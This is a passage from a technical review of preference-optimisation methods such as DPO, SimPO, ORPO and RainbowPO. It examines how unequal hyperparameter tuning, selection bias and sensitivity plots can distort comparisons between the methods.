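| Equal weights | 0.002 | 10⁻⁵ | 45.73 |
| Random weights | 0.002 | 10⁻⁵ | 44.46 |

Lowering beta improved GAW-PO by 5.8 points, six times its reported lead over DPO. Dutulescu and colleagues could have reported a gain of 6.8 points by comparing GAW-PO at its best beta with DPO at its default, as under protocol A. They instead reported the smaller lead as their main result and presented the beta sweep separately.

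The sweep is better evidence for the method than the main table. GAW-PO with a beta of 0.002 scored higher than DPO did at any of the seven betas, at the same learning rate. The controls show that much of the improvement over DPO at that beta comes from weakening the penalty on rejected tokens, even when the weights carry no information about the tokens. The gradient-based weights add 2.1 points over equal weights. More than half of this gain comes from one programming benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.35% and equal weights scored 62.40%.

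But the researchers ran the controls only at a beta of 0.002, which is best for GAW-PO. Equal weights might do better at another beta, so the 2.1 points could overstate the value of the gradient information.

The paper reports standard deviations across three runs but doesn't make clear whether the researchers trained each method three times or only evaluated it three times. Even the SFT model has a standard deviation, although it involved no new training, so its runs can differ only in evaluation. The reported deviations therefore may not show how much the results depend on the training seed. This matters most for the smallest differences, such as the 0.65-point lead over TIS-DPO.

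DPO did best here with a beta near 0.02, and the best values for Qwen3 on Dolci were also well below 0.1. Any new method compared with DPO at a beta of 0.1 on this dataset therefore probably has an advantage.

### Methods with few hyperparameters, or hidden ones

Another response to the cost of tuning is to remove hyperparameters from the loss. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, count one in DPO, two in SimPO, three in KTO and none in their own method. If $\bar p_w$ and $\bar p_l$ are the geometric averages of the token probabilities in the preferred and rejected answers, the SimPER loss is simply

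$$-\bar p_w + \bar p_l.$$

When the average token probability is 0.5 in the preferred answer and 0.4 in the rejected one, the loss is −0.1. Training lowers the loss by raising the first probability and reducing the second. The loss doesn't use a beta, a margin or a reference model.

A loss without hyperparameters leaves less to tune for each dataset, but researchers still have to choose a learning rate, a batch size and the number of passes through the data. Meng and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly affects the results and that the best value differs between methods. A search over four learning rates would give SimPER 4 settings, compared with 48 for SimPO. If all settings were equally good and equally noisy, SimPER's selection bias would be less than half of SimPO's, so SimPER would be at a slight disadvantage in a comparison with a fully tuned SimPO.

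One can also view SimPER as having a hyperparameter $\kappa$ fixed at 1, where the general loss, $-\bar p_w^{\,\kappa} + \bar p_l^{\,\kappa}$, raises both averages to the power $\kappa$. Fixing such a value is a good protocol as long as it stays the same for every model and dataset, because users then get the method that the researchers tested.

Xiao and colleagues show that SimPO's MT-Bench scores vary considerably with gamma, and that the pattern differs between models, as evidence that tuning is a burden. Some of this variation may be noise, because MT-Bench separates models poorly. Their headline result is a lead of up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. An "up to" figure is also selective, because it is the largest of several leads. SimPO's largest lead over DPO is 6.4 points, while its average lead is 5.0.

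Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, go the other way and add hyperparameters to handle noisy labels more precisely. Dr. DPO gives each pair a single weight, whereas PORT gives a weight to each token position. It ranks the log probabilities of all tokens in a training batch and calculates the gap $d_t$ between the percentile ranks of the rejected and the preferred token at position $t$. The weight is

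$$w_t = c\,e^{\rho d_t},$$

where $\rho$ determines how much the gap matters and $c$ scales all weights equally.

The scale $c$ makes it harder to compare PORT fairly with a baseline. In the loss, beta multiplies the weighted sum over all tokens, so doubling $c$ has the same effect as doubling beta. If the weights don't average 1, PORT and DPO train with different effective betas at the same nominal beta, and tuning $c$ amounts to tuning beta. A fair comparison would then require searching over beta for DPO as well. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem in their theoretical analysis by requiring the weights to average 1.

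The same analysis shows why $\rho$ is difficult to choose. In theory, the best weight for a token shrinks exponentially with the product of the token's gradient size and the probability that the pair's label is wrong. The practical formula can be used on real data because it omits this unknown probability. But if the best weights depend on how many labels are wrong, the best $\rho$ probably does too. Zhu and colleagues report consistent gains over methods that weight whole answers, on Anthropic HH and Alpaca Farm and with several kinds of noise. These gains are most useful in practice if they hold with the same $\rho$ at every noise level.

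### Who benefited from the choice of settings

Ahrabian and colleagues describe protocol A as common practice, but none of the four comparisons in the table below is a clear example of it. The advantages that some methods had in these comparisons are less obvious, and in the ROPO experiments the baselines had most of them.

| New method | Choice of its own setting | Choice of the baselines' settings | Changes between conditions | Likely beneficiary |
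|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Search over 48 listed settings | Search over 12 to 64 listed settings | New SimPO values for each of four models | SimPO over DPO, by under one point from luck |
| ROPO | Search on data without added noise | Same, plus a search for the label-smoothing value | Only the label-smoothing value changes with the noise level | Mostly the baselines |
| Dr. DPO | Inherited beta, recommended $\beta'$ of 1.0 | Inherited beta for DPO, no label-smoothing values given | None between noise levels | Dr. DPO, by about one point on the original labels |
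| GAW-PO | Inherited beta, unexplained learning rate of 10⁻⁵ | Published or shared values, mostly with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ | One model and one dataset only | Probably GAW-PO, by an unknown part of 0.97 points |

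## What remains of the differences when every method is tuned

If uneven tuning produced most of the reported leads, they should shrink once researchers tune every method. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this with eight methods, all trained the same way from the same SFT models. They report each method at its best setting for each data condition, as in protocol B.

### Eight methods in one pipeline

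They first fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 208,000 example conversations, then ran each method for one pass over about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. In a separate, simpler task, they trained the 3B model to summarise Reddit posts.

All eight methods give each answer a score $r$ based on its probability. Gorbatovski and colleagues call DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO pairwise because their losses depend only on the difference $r_w - r_l$ between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise, meaning that the loss has separate terms for the two answers.

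ORPO and ASFT show the distinction most clearly because they use the same score, the log odds $r = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the geometric average of the answer's token probabilities. In the form that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested, their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(r_w - r_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma(\beta r_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta r_l).$$

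The plan was to try at least six betas and four learning rates per method, but the appendix lists exceptions. For the 8B model, the listed ranges come to 7 settings for SimPO, 18 each for DPO and IPO, 24 each for ORPO, ASFT and Cal-DPO, 28 for APO-Zero and 36 for NCA. SimPO's count understates the search behind it, because its only learning rate matches the one Meng and colleagues had found for a similar model on the same data.

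If all settings were equally good, the best of 36 scores would on average exceed the best of 7 by 0.77 standard deviations of the noise. Every pointwise method had at least as many settings as every pairwise method, so luck in the larger searches should have favored the pointwise methods.

### What a missing beta cost ORPO and ASFT

ORPO and ASFT were originally one-stage methods. They trained a base model on the SFT loss and the preference loss at the same time, and they had no beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT loss into a separate first stage and added beta to the preference loss. A beta of 1 gives the original preference loss.

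Adding a separate SFT stage and tuning beta both improved ORPO and ASFT. In a preliminary experiment with the 8B model, the SFT stage raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1% for ORPO and from 14.5% to 16.4% for ASFT. In the main 8B experiment, tuning beta then added 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, tuning beta added 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. The best beta for ASFT there was 0.001, a thousandth of the value implied by its original loss.

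Luck explains little of the eight-point difference. If six betas were equally good, the highest-scoring one would beat a single fixed beta by about 1.3 standard deviations of the noise on average, or roughly one point given the standard errors at 8B. Differences between training seeds could add to that, but hardly enough to produce eight points.

At 8B, the tuned ORPO scored 28.25% and DPO scored 26.82%. Subtracting the gain from tuning beta gives an estimate of about 24.8% for ORPO with beta fixed at 1, which would put it two points behind DPO instead of 1.4 ahead. A researcher could tune every hyperparameter in ORPO's published loss and still report a baseline several points too low, because beta is fixed at 1 and doesn't appear in the formula.

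### Results for summaries and chat

The summarisation task barely separates the methods. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 500 posts with reference summaries. The SFT model won 35.6% of the comparisons, seven of the methods won between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT won 87.2%. A win rate near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points with 500 posts, so the order of the top seven is weak evidence of which method is better. Win rates this high also leave little room for any method to show a large advantage.

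The chat results are more informative. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors in brackets for AlpacaEval 2. The 95% confidence intervals for Arena-Hard are about ±1.5 to 2 points. The last column averages the AlpacaEval 2 scores of each method's three best settings.

| Method | Type | 3B, length-controlled | 8B, length-controlled | 8B, Arena-Hard | 8B, average of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
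| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43 (0.58) | 26.82 (0.77) | 19.0 | 26.16 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24 (0.60) | 28.18 (0.83) | 19.1 | 27.07 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56 (0.44) | 27.65 (0.77) | 21.5 | 26.99 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.67 (0.50) | 28.25 (0.71) | 20.9 | 25.67 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36 (0.53) | 23.15 (0.76) | 17.3 | 22.52 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33 (0.53) | 23.21 (0.80) | 15.1 | 22.51 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62 (0.57) | 23.19 (0.82) | 15.2 | 22.75 |
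| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.63 (0.55) | 20.82 (0.79) | 13.5 | 20.26 |

At 8B, the pairwise methods average 5.1 points more than the pointwise ones. Even the lowest pairwise result, DPO's, is 3.6 points above the highest pointwise result, which is more than three standard errors of the difference. ORPO beats ASFT by 7.4 points, although both score an answer in the same way. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that the pairwise methods also did better on Mistral 7B.

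The researchers tested the 8B gap with a permutation test. Eight methods can form two groups of four in 70 ways, and only the real grouping produces a gap as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. This is the lowest value the test can give, and it would be the same if the pairwise methods had led by a tenth of a point each. The size of the gap compared with the standard errors is therefore stronger evidence than the p-value. The test also assumes that the researchers had a reason to group the methods this way before they saw the scores.

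At 3B, the evidence is mixed. The pairwise methods lead by 0.5 points on length-controlled win rate (p = 0.057), 1.5 on raw win rate and 1.4 on Arena-Hard (both p = 0.014), but they are level on MT-Bench. All eight methods roughly doubled the SFT model's length-controlled win rate of 5.0%, so at this size the choice of method mattered much less than whether to do preference training.

### Why comparing the answers might help

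Gorbatovski and colleagues have an explanation for the gap. Suppose training raises the scores of both answers to a prompt by the same amount. A pairwise loss doesn't change, because the difference between the scores is the same. A pointwise loss does change. For ASFT with a beta of 1, its rate of change is

$$p_w + p_l - 1.$$

On a prompt where the answers are easy to predict, the average token probabilities might be 0.8 for the preferred answer and 0.6 for the rejected one. Their sum minus 1 is 0.4, so the loss falls if both scores go down. On a prompt with less predictable answers, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 give −0.6, and the loss falls if both scores go up. The model already ranks the answers correctly in both cases. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to even out differences between prompts that have nothing to do with which answer is better.

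To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained very small neural networks to rank simulated answers. When no prompt had an advantage, all the losses gave the same accuracy. When both answers to half of the prompts got a bonus, the pairwise losses were more accurate in networks with three hidden units. With one hidden unit the results overlapped, and with more than four all the losses did equally well. They conclude that the type of loss matters most for tasks of medium difficulty.

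This would explain why summarisation showed almost no gap, the 3B chat model a small one and the 8B chat model a large one. But the researchers matched these conditions to network sizes after seeing the results, and three hidden units are a loose analogy for a model with eight billion parameters. A better test would be to predict where the gap will appear on a new task.

### A check on mathematics, without a judge

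Mathematics problems have a correct answer, so judge bias can't affect the scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on preference pairs of worked solutions and averaged their success rates across six benchmarks. The pairwise methods led by 0.8 points with the smaller model and 1.5 with the larger.

They also put the same answer score into both types of loss, which isolates the effect of comparing the answers. The AlphaPO score is a modified version of SimPO's, and the forward-KL score comes from a variant of DPO with a different distance measure. The table gives average success rates in percent.

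| Answer score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.6 points at 7B and by 0.9 to 2.4 at 14B. The smallest gaps are about the size of the variation between evaluation runs, but the overall pattern is credible because every gap is in the same direction.

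The same table also weakens the paper's conclusion that the choice of answer score is secondary. At 14B, the pairwise version of the forward-KL score does worse than the pointwise version of the log odds. It also trails DPO by 4.4 points, three times the average gap between pairwise and pointwise methods. Poor tuning may explain some of this, since the forward-KL versions had only one learning rate at 14B and no beta below 0.001. Wu and colleagues found that related distance measures worked best at far smaller betas.

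### Whether any tuned method beats DPO

The paper states in its summary of findings that after tuning "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO". Its tables support this for mathematics, where DPO has the highest average at both model sizes (tied with ORPO at 14B), and for the 3B chat model, where DPO has the highest length-controlled win rate.

The support is weaker for the 8B chat model, where DPO scores lowest of the four pairwise methods on length-controlled win rate, raw win rate and Arena-Hard. ORPO's raw win rate is 28.6%, compared with 23.7% for DPO, a difference of 2.7 standard errors. That is the largest of nine differences between DPO and the other three methods on these measures, so it is less surprising than it would be if it were the only comparison. With length control, ORPO's lead shrinks to 1.4 points.

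ORPO's lead of 1.4 points could mean that the methods are equally good or that the test was too imprecise to show a difference. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.05 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 points in DPO's favour to 3.5 points in ORPO's. The interval includes zero, so we can't conclude that ORPO is better. It also includes leads of more than two points, so someone who considers a two-point gain worthwhile can't conclude that the methods are equivalent.

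The interval would be narrower if the calculation accounted for both models answering the same 805 prompts, and wider if it included differences between training seeds. Halving it by adding prompts alone would take about 3,200 prompts in total. Any advantage over DPO at 8B is therefore probably small, which fits with the similar peaks that Ahrabian and colleagues found, but these results don't rule one out.

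DPO might also have done better with a wider search. For both Llama chat models, its best learning rate was 10⁻⁶, the highest in the grid, and its results got steadily worse at lower rates. Meng and colleagues also stopped their search at 10⁻⁶, so it is still unclear whether a higher rate would have strengthened their DPO baseline.

The search included values of beta well below DPO's original default of 0.1. DPO's best beta was 0.05 for summaries, 0.01 for the 3B chat model, 0.003 for the 8B chat model and 0.005 for Mistral. On mathematics, it was 0.1 for the 7B model and 0.05 for the 14B model. The default was therefore best in one of the six conditions, and in another it was more than 30 times the best value.

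SimPO has a similar problem on mathematics. Its best beta was 20 at both sizes, the highest value tried. It scored the lowest of the four main pairwise methods, 1.3 points behind DPO at both sizes. At 14B, about 70% of that gap comes from a single benchmark, MinervaMath. The gap is large compared with the variation between evaluation runs, so it is probably real for these trained models, but a wider search could reduce it.

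### Peak scores and the top-three check

Gorbatovski and colleagues compare each method's peak score, selected on the same benchmarks they report. The resulting selection bias would have favoured the pointwise methods, so it matters less for the gap between pairwise and pointwise methods than for the order within each group.

Averaging each method's three best settings reduces the influence of any single lucky run. At 8B, the lowest pairwise average, 25.67%, is well above the highest pointwise one, 22.75%, so the pairwise methods' lead doesn't depend on a few lucky runs. But the order of the pairwise methods changes. ORPO drops from first to last because its three best scores are much further apart than those of the other methods. Its top score may come from a narrow range of good settings that a user could find, but it may also be a lucky result that a user couldn't repeat.

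Averaging each method's three best settings removes only part of the selection bias. If 24 settings were equally good, the best score would on average be 1.95 standard deviations above the true score, and the average of the top three would still be 1.56 above it. The check also treats methods unequally when they tried different numbers of settings, since three settings are nearly half of SimPO's seven but one twelfth of NCA's 36.

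### How far tuning closes the gap between DPO and SimPO

SimPO's lead over DPO was 3.8 to 6.4 points in the original paper. In the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO led by 0.8 points at 8B and DPO led by 0.9 at 3B, and both differences are within the noise.

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) found a more persistent lead with a different starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first compared the methods after one pass through the data. Then they trained DPO and SimPO for three passes and tuned the hyperparameters of both. Two judge models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, scored the responses on the same benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

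| Judge and measure | DPO, one pass | SimPO, one pass | SimPO's lead | DPO, tuned | SimPO, tuned | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 37.95 | 47.96 | 10.0 | 43.65 | 48.40 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 37.36 | 41.17 | 3.8 | 43.94 | 44.57 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, length-controlled | 55.46 | 61.94 | 6.5 | 60.13 | 60.90 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, raw | 54.03 | 54.22 | 0.2 | 58.20 | 56.46 | −1.7 |

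With the extra passes, SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO shrinks by more than half when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and nearly disappears when Llama 3 70B is. Most of the change comes from DPO's improvement, since SimPO gained little. A comparison after a single pass would have understated DPO's performance even though it treated both methods identically.

SimPO's remaining lead of 4.8 points is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. It is similar to SimPO's original lead of 4.4 points on this starting model, but it depends heavily on the judge and on the correction for length. SimPO's answers were about a fifth shorter than DPO's, which suggests that much of its lead comes from matching DPO's quality with shorter answers.

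### Which parts of RainbowPO survive

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know which ideas in the many DPO variants actually help. They sorted the ideas into seven components, tested them on top of DPO and combined the three most promising in a new method, RainbowPO. One is length normalisation, as in SimPO. Another mixes DPO's reference model with SimPO's margin. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the average log probabilities per token of the two answers under the model being trained, and $b_w$ and $b_l$ the same averages under the reference model. With these two components, the loss is

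$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \alpha\beta(b_w - b_l) - (1-\alpha)\gamma\big).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives SimPO, and setting it to 1 gives DPO with length normalisation. The third component, contextual scaling, multiplies everything inside $\sigma$ by a factor that depends on how uncertain the reference model is about the answers.

RainbowPO scored 51.7%, compared with 48.4% for tuned SimPO and 43.7% for tuned DPO. However, RainbowPO contains SimPO as a special case, so a complete search over $\alpha$ and the scaling factor could never do worse than SimPO on the benchmark used for tuning. Zhao and colleagues instead added one component at a time and tuned its most important hyperparameter. One step changed only the learning-rate warm-up, which is part of the training recipe rather than the loss, and raised the score by 1.1 points.

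When components were removed from the full method one at a time, removing length normalisation lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6.0 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 6.5 with Llama 3 70B. Removing contextual scaling lowered it by 3.1 and 0.6 points. Removing the mixed reference lowered it by 1.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo but raised it by 0.7 with Llama 3 70B. Length normalisation clearly helps, the benefit of contextual scaling depends on the judge, and the experiment is too noisy to tell whether the mixed reference helps.

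Yet DPO and IPO, which don't normalise for length, did about as well as SimPO and ORPO in the 8B experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues. The hyperparameter search there included much smaller betas than usual, which may have made up for the lack of normalisation. The two studies also used different starting models and preference pairs, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

ORPO's results differ much more. Zhao and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% for ORPO after one pass, the same as for the model before preference training and 15 points below DPO. They describe ORPO in its original form, with the SFT loss and no beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that keeping the SFT loss while starting from an SFT model lowered ORPO from 24.1% to 13.4%. ORPO can therefore look useless or competitive depending on the form used as the baseline.

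### Twenty variants without tuning

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with 19 variants on GSM8K, using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Instead of tuning each method, Li kept the settings fixed and ran each method five times. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that researchers should put less effort into new loss functions.

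SimPO's result is weak evidence of how well the method works. Li describes the settings as published defaults, but lists a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5 for SimPO, whereas Meng and colleagues used betas of 2.0 and 2.5. With Li's values, the expression inside $\sigma$ reaches zero only when the preferred answer's average log probability is 5 higher than the rejected answer's, which means its average token probability must be about 148 times as high. In one of the original settings, it need only be 2.2 times as high. With a 7B model, however, Li's values gave SimPO the highest score of the five methods tested, 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO, so a bad setting can evidently do harm at one model size but not at another.

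The lack of significant winners is also weaker evidence than it seems. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO, with a p-value of 0.013. Because there were 19 comparisons, Li used a stricter threshold of 0.0026 to limit false positives. At that threshold, the confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from roughly −2 to +10 points. Li states that five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but this can't be right if a four-point difference fails the test.

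The estimate of the noise is uncertain too. DPO's standard deviation across the five runs was 2.27 points. Li then found that a software fault had kept the order of the training data the same for every seed. After fixing it and retraining five of the methods three times each, Li measured a standard deviation of only 0.61 for DPO. In these new runs, IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points, more than eight times the standard error of the difference. Three runs are few, but the difference looks real at these settings. Both methods used a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ without a search, so it is unknown whether the difference would remain after tuning.

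## Sensitivity plots: how to draw them and what they can hide

A sensitivity plot graphs a method's score against one or more hyperparameters, showing how quickly the score drops away from the best setting. Well-tuned methods often reach similar peak scores, so this drop may matter more to users who can do only a few training runs. Papers often include a sensitivity plot as evidence that a new method needs little tuning, but the same method can look robust or fragile depending on how the researchers draw the plot.

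### Slices and profiles

In a slice, researchers vary one hyperparameter, such as beta, and keep the others fixed. In a profile, they retune the other hyperparameters at each value of beta and plot the best score. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, calls profiles "isolation plots". It recommends retuning the learning rate for almost every comparison, because the best learning rate tends to change when anything else does.

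The following invented scores for one method on one dataset show how much the two kinds of plot can differ:

| | beta = 0.01 | beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 24 | 25 |
| High learning rate | 12 | 31 |
| Profile (better of the two) | 24 | 31 |

At the low learning rate, the model stays close to the SFT model whatever beta is, so the slice is nearly flat and the method looks stable. At the high learning rate, a small beta lets the model move too far, and the method looks fragile, with a gap of 19 points compared with 7 for the profile. If a paper plotted its new method at the low learning rate and the baseline at the high one, the new method would look more robust even if the two methods were identical.

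Slices can also lead a search to the wrong setting. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) took a common shortcut. It first varied DPO's learning rate with beta fixed at 0.2, then varied beta at the best learning rate, and found only modest differences in both steps. In the invented table, someone who takes this shortcut starting from a beta of 0.01 picks the low learning rate, then a beta of 0.1, and stops at 25, six points below the best setting.

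*Pre-DPO* (2025) reduces this risk. Its first stage compares betas at a single learning rate, and its second stage tests the two best at four more learning rates. In the invented table, this would find the score of 31. With more betas, however, the search would drop one that ranked third at the first learning rate without testing it at the others.

In the GAW-PO sweep, DPO collapsed at small betas, but the learning rate was fixed at five times the one Dutulescu and colleagues used for DPO in their main table. A lower learning rate might have prevented part of the collapse.

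Users who plan to keep a recipe's learning rate need the slice at that learning rate, while users who will run their own search need the profile. But each point on a profile is the highest of several noisy scores, one per learning rate. If four learning rates were equally good and their noise independent, every point would be too high by about one standard deviation of the noise. This bias matters little if all methods get the same number of tries. In their 8B chat experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues took the best of four learning rates at each beta for most methods, but used only one for SimPO. SimPO's results are therefore a slice, which puts it at a slight disadvantage against the other methods' profiles.

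### Drawing a plot that supports a comparison

A plot that helps readers compare a new method with a baseline takes five steps:

1. Make one panel for each data condition, with the same vertical scale in all of them. Plot both methods in each panel and add the SFT model's score as a horizontal line.
2. Space the values of the hyperparameter evenly on a logarithmic scale, and extend the range until the score clearly falls on both sides of the peak. Include runs that failed.
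3. At each value, search over the learning rate and any other hyperparameters that interact with it, with the same number of tries for both methods.
4. Retrain the winning combination at each value with several new seeds. Plot each new run as a separate dot and leave out the run that won the search.
5. Mark the default setting and the setting used in the paper's main table.

The second step matters because when the peak is at the edge of the range, the best value may lie outside the range. Google recommends widening the search whenever the best point is near the boundary. The fourth step removes the advantage of a lucky seed, and scoring the new runs on new prompts also removes the advantage of favourable prompts.

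With five betas, four learning rates, two methods and four data conditions, the search takes 160 training runs. Rerunning the best learning rate for each beta, method and data condition with three new seeds adds 120 more. Repeating the whole grid with three seeds would take 480.

Three seeds may still be too few. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting in six simple environments. They then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned and compared the algorithms with fewer runs. With three runs per setting, the ranking of the algorithms was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers on Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum), but in only 7% on Cartpole (balancing a pole). With 30 runs, the figures were 22% and 0%.

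Plotting each run as a separate dot also shows patterns that an average hides. One algorithm's runs on Cartpole, all with the same default setting, fell into two groups. About 70% scored near 20 and the rest near 250, so the average of roughly 90 describes neither group. The best step size depended on whether Patterson and colleagues looked at the highest, average or lowest scores. Preference training may vary less between seeds, but researchers have rarely measured this variation.

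On the finished plot, the vertical distance between the baseline's default mark and its peak is how much performance the baseline lost because it wasn't tuned. If the new method's mark is at different hyperparameter values in different panels, its researchers chose the value separately for each dataset.

### What incomplete plots hide

Many papers plot only the new method. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which introduces another DPO variant, reports that adjusting one of the method's parameters caused no substantial loss, and describes the method as relatively insensitive. It also calls the method more stable than existing alternatives. ξ-DPO's scores are enough to test the claim of low sensitivity, but testing the claim of greater stability also requires the alternatives' scores over a comparable range.

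A plot for one dataset can mislead users about another. Meng and colleagues plotted both DPO and SimPO against beta, but only for Mistral-Base, where smaller betas could improve the win rate. In some other conditions, such as Llama-3-Instruct, the beta of 10 mentioned earlier worked better.

Evidence of this problem also comes from algorithms that learn to control robots and play video games. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) measures how strongly each hyperparameter's value correlates with the score. Across 57 continuous-control environments, the three most influential hyperparameters accounted for 54 to 78% of the total correlation, depending on the algorithm, but the top three often differed between environments. Across 54 Atari games, the learning rate was the most influential for every algorithm. This measure uses rank correlation, so it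 can miss a hyperparameter whose best value is in the middle of the range, because the score's rise and fall, which a plot would show, cancel out.

A sensitivity plot can make almost any method look stable if it covers only a narrow range of hyperparameter values. *Pre-DPO* searches betas from 0.005 to 1.0 for DPO, a 200-fold range, but only 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. These ranges follow earlier work and are reasonable for tuning, but in a sensitivity plot drawn from these runs, SimPO's curve would probably be flat simply because beta hardly changes.

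Noise can have the opposite effect and make a stable method look sensitive. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a table of twelve combinations of learning rate and training length, each with one seed and 224 test prompts. A win rate near 50% on 224 prompts has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If all twelve combinations were equally good, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 11 points on average with independent noise, or 8 points if the scores had a correlation of 0.5. The paper sensibly uses the table to describe sensitivity, not to rank or select settings. But without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the settings.

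The choice of vertical axis matters too. As Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's target margin gamma, the trained models ranked more held-out answer pairs correctly, but their win rate rose and then fell. A reader who saw only a plot of ranking accuracy might conclude that gamma should be as large as possible.

Even a complete plot doesn't justify per-dataset selection in the main table. If a method is robust, using one setting for every dataset barely lowers its scores, so its inventors can report the single-setting scores there. If those scores are much lower than the per-dataset ones, the method isn't robust in the way that matters to someone who won't tune it. In experiments by Patterson and colleagues, a neural-network version of Q-learning looked reliable when they tuned it for each environment, but with the best single setting for all six, it did worse than random actions in two of them.

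### Why DPO and SimPO can't share a beta axis

A plot with beta on the horizontal axis is misleading when it compares DPO with SimPO, because beta multiplies a sum over tokens in DPO and an average per token in SimPO. A DPO beta of 0.01 is equivalent to multiplying the per-token average by 0.5 for an answer of 50 tokens, by 2 for 200 tokens, and by 8 for 800 tokens. The conversion between the two betas therefore depends on the length of the answer.

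Gamma adds another difference. SimPO's loss contains

$$\beta(a_w - a_l) - \gamma = \beta\Big[(a_w - a_l) - \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\Big],$$

where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are again the two answers' average log probabilities per token. The target for their difference is $\gamma/\beta$. If gamma stays at 1.0 while beta rises from 1.0 to 2.5, the target falls from 1.0 to 0.4, so the slice changes two things at once. Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided this in their 8B experiment by keeping $\gamma/\beta$ at 0.5.

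An alternative is to measure how many points a method loses when users move one dataset's best setting to another dataset. This loss is in the same units for every method. In the earlier invented example with datasets X, Y and Z, the average loss over the six possible moves is 4.5 points. Selection noise inflates this figure because each dataset's best setting may have won partly by luck, so the winning settings need new runs here as well. With DPO on the two larger Qwen3 models, Mahadik and colleagues found that one dataset's best setting was the worst in the grid on another.

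Adkins and colleagues also suggest plotting each method as a single point, with its tuned score on the vertical axis and the sensitivity measure described earlier on the horizontal axis. Methods on the same upward diagonal have the same single-setting score. The two PPO variants that help only users who tune lie above plain PPO but below its diagonal.

A third option is to ignore the values of the hyperparameters and compare the distribution of scores over all the settings in a search.

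### The percentile comparison by Ahrabian and colleagues

The 2024 preprint *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO*, by Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO in this way. LN-DPO is DPO with each answer's log probability ratio divided by the answer's length. The preprint was later published in the Findings of NAACL 2025 as *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*.

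They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium model on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety, and tested it on prompts from a different dataset, HH-RLHF. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers. According to the preprint, every method had the same four learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and either one or three passes through the data. The rest of the grid differed:

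| Method | Betas | Gammas | Settings, if fully crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5, from 0.01 to 0.5 | None | 40 |
| LN-DPO | 6, from 1.0 to 3.5 | None | 48 |
| SimPO | 4, from 1.0 to 2.5 | 6, from 0.5 to 1.6 | 192 |

At their best settings, the methods were close. DPO's average reward was 1.6, LN-DPO's was 0.3% higher and SimPO's was 2.7% higher. The preprint describes LN-DPO and SimPO as consistently beating DPO at these settings, while the abstract of the published version describes all three as performing similarly. The published description better fits the direct comparisons between the best models.

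Ahrabian and colleagues then repeated the comparison with each method's 75th-percentile model, which scored higher than 75% of the method's other settings. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method's answer got the higher reward. The rest are presumably ties.

| Comparison | Best settings | Lead | 75th-percentile settings | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-DPO against DPO | 49.5 to 49.0 | 0.4 | 51.8 to 45.7 | 6.1 |
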